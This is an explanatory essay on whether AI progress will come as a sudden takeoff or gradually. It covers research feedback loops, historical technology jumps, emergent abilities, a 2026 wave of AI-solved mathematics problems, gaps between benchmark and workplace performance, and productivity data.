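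People who expect a takeoff reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments that train such a model. More capable researchers may also spot a bad idea before testing it, learn more from each test, or work on problems that need few chips. This reply is strongest if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models.

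Evidence suggests that they often can't. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a company with enough clever algorithms but no additional computing power eventually stops improving, because it can't train models large enough to benefit from them. Some of the software progress behind the estimates of r would then have depended on growing computing power.

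AI could also help produce more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human professional. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for many more chips. This would weaken the compute objection, but it would take several years because companies would first have to build factories and power plants. A takeoff that relied on this loop would be slower than a software-only takeoff and more visible from outside.

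Companies could narrow the uncertainty by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### From the loop to a forecast

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model combined these pieces to forecast the whole takeoff. In the model, AI attracts investment, improves chips and software, and gradually takes over research. In the central scenario, automation rises from 20% to 100% in roughly three years, and superintelligence follows within another year.

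One of Davidson's examples shows why the last stage is so fast. It starts with 20,000 researchers who double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. By the time AI reaches human level, the next doubling might take 100 times as much work, or four million years. But the chips that trained such an AI could run perhaps 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. If all the copies could work in parallel as productively as people, they would do that work in about two weeks.

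That last condition matters a lot. Davidson's full model allows for crowding among researchers and uses a ρ of −0.5, but still produces a very fast takeoff under most plausible settings. Computing power keeps growing in the model, so the fourfold limit in the table above doesn't apply for long. Setting the benefit of additional researchers close to zero does remove the explosion. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a takeoff even after AI had automated all research.

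The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, uses the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a company's programming, then models how AI acquires research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. With one developer's preferred settings, the model estimated that AI sped up software research only 1.1-fold in early 2026. Most of the acceleration it predicted was therefore still to come, and nobody could yet check it. METR's Kwa reduced the model to eight parameters, and this version predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. It is easier to examine but shares many of the original's assumptions.

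All these models let progress speed up continuously, but a company needs time to design, train and test each new generation of AI. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that, with this delay, ability can head for infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose each generation takes a month, and software efficiency grows twofold in the first month, fourfold in the second, eightfold in the third, and so on. After four months, the software is 1,024 times as efficient, even though the generations never get shorter. A takeoff therefore doesn't require a true singularity.

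In a November discussion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two forecasters how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who has estimated the returns to research in several fields, said around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said more than 50%. Their central dates are much further apart than these probabilities suggest. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

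## Can steady inputs produce sudden jumps in ability?

People who expect gradual change often point out that computing power, loss and most measures of ability have followed fairly smooth curves. But some skills are almost useless below a minimum level, so smooth improvement can still produce a jump in results. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this mostly by analogy. Language models later provided some data, and a much larger test came in 2026, when AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems by the dozen.

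### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Yudkowsky's best-known example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first increase changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky wrote that this "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

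Yudkowsky's other main example is the nuclear chain reaction. Each atom that splits causes k more to split, on average, so the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

| k | What follows from one split atom |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | About 10 atoms split in total |
| 0.99 | About 100 atoms split in total |
| 1.01 | After 1,000 rounds, about 21,000 atoms split per round, and the number keeps growing |

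Raising k by 2%, from 0.99 to 1.01, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows until something stops it. AI research that feeds on itself has the same kind of threshold at r = 1.

Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could still make their descendants much better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but never hired a sales department. Its sales would leap once it hired one, but few companies that want to make money go years without doing so.

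Yudkowsky answered that brains shaped by making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to design nuclear plants. A broad ability can therefore be a side effect of training for something else. This answer is somewhat convincing for language models, since pretraining optimizes them to predict text and companies discover many of the resulting skills afterwards. Christiano's reply is more convincing for skills that companies measure and train directly, such as programming.

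The evolutionary example is also a poor guide to calendar time. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate humans from chimpanzees, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. Astral Codex Ten scales this proportion to the history of AI since 1955 and gets about one year, though it calls the comparison very forced. Even a gradual passage from chimpanzee to human level could be quick.

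### How often does technology jump?

Yudkowsky supported his case with the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the Go program AlphaGo, and Christiano supported his with chess programs and ships. AI Impacts tried to replace these examples with a count. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came.

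| Size of the jump | Trends with at least one | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 of 38 (53%) | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 of 38 (39%) | 39 |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 of 38 (32%) | 14, from ten events |

The 32% is too high as an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for selecting cases. Its researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused jumps, and took suggestions from other people. They say the cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, so they treat the result as a loose upper bound.

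The count is also hard to turn into a forecast. Large, clear jumps came about once per thousand years in each trend, which would mean a 1% chance per decade. But they also made up 1.4% of new data points, and AI systems set records often. With ten records a year, that rate would mean a 13% chance of a large jump each year. The two rates differ because some series go back thousands of years and contain few records.

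Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped. The best chess programs' ratings never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't jump that much either with AlexNet, the 2012 system that many people regard as the start of the deep learning boom, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition data for comparison.

### Why the past jumps happened

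The causes of the ten events are more useful to know than how many events there were. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them, and seven are listed here.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress | Likely reason for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New physics, a critical mass and a huge programme |
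| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable is useless until it spans the whole ocean |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | A missile that flies so far must be extremely fast |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | about 400 | One engineer wanted to build an enormous ship |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 | Aeroplanes finally had the range |
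| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | The German army wanted to frighten Paris |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can cause a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped in one day, although aeroplanes had improved gradually over sixteen years.

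The missile was even more predictable. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who followed rocket speeds could have foreseen that a sudden jump would come when rockets became that fast. Such a forecast requires knowing both the trend and the threshold.

The size of several of these jumps also depends on the measure or past trend used for comparison. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warship sizes had followed.

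Other jumps were the start of a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductors rose 0.41 degrees a year until around the time of the 1987 discovery, then 5.7 degrees a year. Someone who saw only the first new record could not have known whether it was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The debate's first data on AI itself came from language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On such tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and translation from only a few examples as instances. Wei and colleagues concluded that these abilities could not be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller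 models' scores.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring created the jumps. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) expresses the idea as a formula, in which xⁿ can look abrupt even if x improves steadily. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50) at 90% accuracy per step, and about 61% of the time at 99%.

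That improvement is larger than it sounds, because errors have become ten times rarer. The next table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 53% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 73% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 86% | 53% |

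The model almost always fails the 200-step task for two years, then succeeds more than half the time three years later, even though its error rate never changes suddenly. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Reasoning models correct some of their errors, so real curves can differ a lot.

Schaeffer and his co-authors found that most of the measures in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed no emergent abilities. They also designed an experiment to make image networks appear to jump in ability. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes their claim that emergence disappears under other measures. It lists four tasks on which scores still jump, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

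Du and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a smooth score can improve before a model has learned anything useful. One of the smooth measures in the 2023 paper was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

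Du and colleagues define emergence by a model's pretraining loss instead of its size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they find that abilities appear once this loss falls below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains even with smooth scoring. The 2025 paper also cites research that explains emergence differently. In that account, models get better at learning from examples in the prompt, and this one skill makes many others seem to appear.

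The 2023 reply therefore explains many of the jumps and probably not all of them. It is also less reassuring than its term "mirage" suggests, because people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one fatal bug may not run. A forecaster could see such a jump coming by tracking errors per step, but would also need to know how many steps the task has, which nobody knows for an unsolved problem.

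### The mathematics wave of 2026

Mathematics has since become the most dramatic case. As late as 2025, most of AI's successes were on exam problems with known answers.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit-distance conjecture |
| July 2026 | Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude Fable find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939 |
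| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes ten results on problems that had seen no main progress for at least a decade |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 papers on 372 open problems |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and internal Claude models prove the Riemann hypothesis |

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Since the old pace was less than one a year, the wave packed more than 34 years of progress into half a year.

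AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which gives an older estimate, found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after being proposed. At that rate, resolving 32 problems out of 100 would take 56 years, even longer than under the newer estimate. By either estimate, the count of solved problems jumped by decades' worth of progress, which AI Impacts would class as a moderate discontinuity.

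The AI results in mathematics don't seem to come from one narrow technique. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though a computer might be expected to do best at searching for them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the share was also about a fifth in OpenAI's October release. The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI's model had applied one of his favourite techniques to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

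### Did discovery speed up everywhere?

A general leap in AI ability should speed up many kinds of discovery at once. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (14 August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries to check whether the pace had changed since January 2026. They found that discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and discovery in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, but they found no clear change in optimisation (making programs and algorithms more efficient).

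The vulnerability counts rose very quickly:

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily mean that bug-finding ability improved, since people were also spending far more on the search. The increase was generally smaller for severe vulnerabilities. AI was credited with only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 total, although many finders may not mention using it.

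Up to August, there was little evidence of acceleration in mathematics. Combinatorics papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) had found in June that papers did not contain more results than before. METR therefore relied on lists of famous problems, where AI had contributed to three solutions in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The October release came less than two months later.

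The optimisation records are harder to explain, because a program can check the results, and many people think AI advances fastest where that is possible. Stockfish, the chess program, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI made five contributions, which together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

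METR suggests four possible reasons for the unevenness: people spend more on AI in some fields, some problems suit AI better, companies keep some discoveries secret, and some records are poor. Secrecy is especially plausible for methods that make AI itself more efficient.

The scoring dispute suggests another reason. A list of open problems counts only complete solutions, so it can stay flat while partial progress builds up. A steady gain in ability would look steady in a speed record, which rises a little with every small improvement.

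Matrix multiplication seems to contradict this. Its record is the exponent that describes how the work grows with matrix size, and in August METR saw no acceleration in it. The six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. Then in October OpenAI published a method that brought it to 2.25, as Andreas Maier reported in November. That drop equals about 700 years of progress at the pace since 2010, or about 15 years at the average pace since 1969. The record uses a graded scale and has more than fifty years of history, so this is one of the clearest jumps of 2026. The drop still doesn't show that AI's ability jumped, because every earlier record was a human proof, and AI overtook human work here as aeroplanes overtook ships.

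### A jump in ability or a threshold?

A steady rise in ability can produce a wave of solved problems about as large as the one seen in mathematics. In an invented example, a model can solve 0.5% of 4,000 equally hard open problems. Its ability rises by 14 ECI points a year, the pace since late 2024, and its success rate responds to ability as steeply as success rates do on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Time | Share solved | Problems solved |
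|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5% | 20 |
| 6 months | 2.1% | 86 |
| 1 year | 8.7% | 347 |
| 18 months | 29% | 1,170 |
| 2 years | 64% | 2,570 |

OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%), close to the third row. The match is a coincidence, and the example's results depend heavily on its assumptions. If success rose as gradually as it does on WeirdML, the model would solve only 61 problems after a year. Nobody has measured how steeply success rises on open problems.

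Several facts support the view that continuous progress crossed a threshold. The general index was still close to its trend line in October. Epoch AI's mathematics index did start rising faster, but this happened with the first reasoning models, long before the wave. AI also solved problems roughly in order of difficulty. In August, Understanding AI counted 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's collection as solved, mostly less interesting ones. The Decoder reported that AI had solved none in the two hardest categories.

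Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a weaker predecessor. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function, which govern the spacing of prime numbers, all lie on the centre line of a strip. OpenAI's October release included a proof that a quarter of the strip, along its two edges, contains no zeros. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver. This fits Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version comes first, but the full proof followed only six and a half weeks later, too soon for almost anyone to use the weaker result as a warning.

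Part of the jump also came from OpenAI giving its model thousands of problems and releasing the results on one day. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, though the partial Riemann result probably cost much more. At that price, earlier models might have solved some of the problems if anyone had tried them. Clearing such a backlog would be a one-time gain.

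The case for a real jump rests mainly on OpenAI's Astra model and on experts' surprise. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz wrote in August that it was unclear how far Astra led the best released models in mathematics, but suspected a substantial jump in scientific reasoning. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that the partial Riemann result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Such surprise is weak evidence of a jump, because mathematicians could see finished proofs but had no data on how reliable the models' individual steps were becoming.

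The wave looks more like fast, continuous progress crossing a threshold than a jump in the underlying ability, though a moderate step with Astra is quite possible. The published success rates can't rule out such a step. Understanding AI guessed in August that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried, OpenAI later announced a rate of 45%, and the October figure was 9%. Nobody has shown that these rates refer to the same problems, so they don't establish a trend.

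OpenAI could settle much of this by running its older models on the same 4,000 problems with the same budget. If the success rate rose gradually from model to model, the threshold explanation would be right. If it stayed near zero until Astra and then jumped to 9%, without a similar jump in the models' reliability on single steps, Yudkowsky's last gear would fit better.

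## Does faster progress on tests mean a surge in the wider world?

Many people accept that AI's test results are improving very fast but still expect gradual change in the wider world. They think tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, and that most organisations need years to adapt to a new technology. Williams shares much of this view but knows of no decisive argument for it.

### Horizons inside the AI companies

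In November 2026, Naam compared time horizons on tests with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. The comparison uses the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The test horizons, which Naam estimated from the models' ECI scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

He also estimated that the best test horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

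Twelve minutes sounds far too short for systems that prove famous theorems, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) helps to explain the figure. The company took tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents and grouped them by how long a person would probably need. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

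The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives newer success rates, counting only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The two horizons in the table are rough estimates from fitting METR's success formula to those rates, based on the assumption that every task took about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, depending on its group.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
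| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. An agent can therefore finish almost half of all three-hour tasks and still have a very short 80% horizon, because it also fails at many shorter ones. An agent's success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

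Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than expected from test trends. In the table, the 80% horizon did rise slowly, by only about a quarter in seven months. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in the same period, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tests, but not dramatically slower.

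Both growth rates are uncertain because researchers changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to give an agent could explain part of the improvement. Researchers also began delegating more ambitious work, which would make the improvement look smaller.

Forecasts depend more on whether the gap is growing than on its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents' performance at work would trail their performance on tests by about 18 months. If the gap kept growing, the delay would also grow.

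### How much of the gap is real?

Naam discusses three objections to the comparison: some real tasks are impossible, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and the ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons.

The point about impossible tasks is the most serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or give instructions too vague for anyone to follow. METR's test tasks have clear instructions, and people have completed most of them. A few impossible tasks barely change the 50% horizon but can greatly shorten the 80% horizon, because they make up much of the 20% failure rate it allows. The next table shows OpenAI's October figures with different shares of impossible tasks removed.

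| Share of tasks that nobody could do | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be almost five times as long, but still well short of the test results. OpenAI hasn't published the true share of impossible tasks.

Anthropic's lead can explain less. In October, its models tied with OpenAI's for first place on the ECI. In November, its strongest internal model scored ten points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's own version of the index. If the horizon still doubles with every five points or so, as it did when the ECI launched, the internal model's horizon is about four times as long. Naam can't check this directly, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data about its internal work.

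The objection to the ECI somewhat weakens the case for Naam's larger ratios. METR measured the 50% horizon of the best models at about a working week in November. The 80% horizon is usually five to ten times shorter, so it should be about four to eight hours. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for September therefore looks several times too high. The smaller ratios are more plausible, since 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, which is within that range.

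Two differences in measurement also make the internal figures look worse. METR times people who are new to the project, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same task counts as shorter. In the internal horizon, a task counts as a failure if someone had to help, although one correction from a researcher may take only a few minutes. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

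On these figures, the gap at 80% success is probably between threefold and thirtyfold. That is too large to dismiss, but the published data don't show that performance on real work has stopped rising with test scores.

### From a passed test to a finished product

Code that passes its tests may still be unusable. METR reported in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real fixes to public software.

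Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all 47 in the past. METR therefore used 68%, not 100%, as the baseline for the AI. On average, the models still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Some changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

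The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what they can do. The newest model in the study was from late 2025. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise almost 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counted only record-setting models, the difference shrank to about 4 points a year and could have been due to chance. The study gives good evidence of a gap between test scores and acceptance, but little evidence about whether the gap is growing.

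Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests in this kind of benchmark may check for one particular solution and so reject others that work.

Writing code is also only one step in producing software. In a 2026 study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

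One simple explanation is that the other steps in making a release didn't get faster. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%, because people would still have to choose features, review changes and fix the problems users report. AI could speed up these steps too, but many depend on judgement, and models were much weaker at that in METR's newer tests. The small effect on downloads suggests another limit, since more releases don't give people more time to use them.

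### Adoption as the speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods may improve within months, but organisations change much more slowly because they have to retrain staff, rewrite rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

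"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took about forty years. Better motors could not have replaced that redesign.

In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, the authors expect adoption to be slower still. One of their examples is a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. After an experience like that, a hospital will want evidence from its own wards before it trusts another test score.

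High adoption figures don't refute this argument. VentureBeat reports that business adoption of AI has reached 88%, according to Stanford's AI Index, but a company can count as an adopter after giving a few employees a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share must be much higher now, but the survey still shows that many people can use AI before it changes much of their work.

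The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a factory had to buy motors and move walls, whereas a software update can give every customer a better model on the same day. More capable AI might also do some of the reorganising itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where law, liability or trust causes the delay, because a more capable model doesn't remove those obstacles.

### Does AI research need the rest of the economy?

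People who expect a takeoff can accept that adoption will be slow almost everywhere but argue that AI research is an exception. A few companies do most of this research, their staff know the technology well, and they don't need a regulator's permission to let an agent edit a training script.

OpenAI's figures support this reply, since its researchers went from modest to heavy use of coding agents within months, whereas factories took decades to adapt to electricity. At the start of 2026, the typical researcher used the agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of output a day, and The Rundown AI gives $2,400 for October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

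METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also found a sizeable benefit in a controlled pilot study. People had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, the benefit over working without it could be larger. However, a script's running time is easy to measure, and agents tend to do best on tasks of that kind.

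Heavy use of agents hasn't yet produced an equal rise in research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents rose about tenfold after July, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, since the two companies have similar models. But experiments can become more useful without becoming more numerous, and a shortage of chips limits how many a company can run.

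Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Owen also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

AI research may also need information from the outside world. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a method that works in a small experiment will also work in a large one. Companies can check this themselves, so AI can practise it. The other is knowing whether a higher score means the model is more useful to people, which is much harder to check without putting the model to real use.

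In ronbodkin's forecasting model, AI surpasses the top human experts in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve equally fast. If the kind that depends on outside use improves at a sixth of that pace, the date moves to February 2029. The exact delay means little because ronbodkin assumed the slower pace, but the example shows how this dependence could delay a takeoff by more than a year without preventing it.

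Slow adoption could also hold back research by limiting the revenue that pays for chips, even if researchers never had to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. This limit would take effect gradually, because companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use over the next year or two.

### Nordhaus's tests

If AI is about to transform the economy, signs should appear in the national accounts. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his analysis, whether this happens depends on how easily computing can replace other goods in what people buy and other inputs in what companies produce.

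On the buyers' side, the important figure is the share of spending on the fast-growing part of the economy. Suppose that part's output grows 50% a year and everything else grows 2%.

| Fast part's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 26% |

When a product gets cheaper, its share of spending can rise or fall, depending on how much more of it people buy. If the price falls by 30% and people buy 50% more, they spend 5% more on it. If they buy only 20% more, they spend 16% less. In the second case, the fast-improving part of the economy becomes less important as it improves, and growth depends increasingly on slow-changing services such as personal care.

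If machines can easily replace workers, companies will use more and more capital per worker. A growing share of income should then go to the owners of capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster. Nordhaus looked for signs like these in US data, found most of them missing, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in November, partly because of investment in AI. That is fast for the United States but far below the 19% a year that Christiano's "slow takeoff" requires. Growth is also partly the wrong measure, because building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive.

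Productivity has not surged. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour worked than a year earlier, near the bottom of the range for the past two years. If AI were already transforming most work, this figure should be higher.

Employees' share of national income has fallen, which is the direction of change Nordhaus tests for. Their pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. But the change is small, and profits can rise for reasons other than machines replacing workers.

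### What the economy can show this early

Productivity, like total output, gives only a late warning of a fast-growing effect. Suppose productivity ordinarily grows 2% a year, and AI adds 0.1 percentage points at first, a contribution that doubles every year.

| Year | AI's contribution | Total productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 points | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.4 points | 2.4% |
| 4 | 1.6 points | 3.6% |
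| 6 | 6.4 points | 8.4% |

Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, so economists would be unlikely to notice the effect in year 2 and might still disagree about it in year 4. By year 6, growth would be about four times its ordinary rate.

The 2.1% figure is therefore good evidence that no economy-wide takeoff had begun by autumn 2026, but weak evidence about whether one will begin by 2030. Ordinary productivity growth at this stage is consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual path and a takeoff that starts in AI research. The figure is even weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, because a few thousand people at AI companies could work two or three times as fast without visibly changing the average output of more than a hundred million American workers.

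## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

People on every side of the dispute have made forecasts about AI for specific dates, and many of those dates have now passed. Most forecasters underestimated progress in what AI systems can do. Forecasts about jobs, public opinion and other effects on the wider world have more often overestimated the speed of change.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views of takeoff would lead to different forecasts. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano recorded the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

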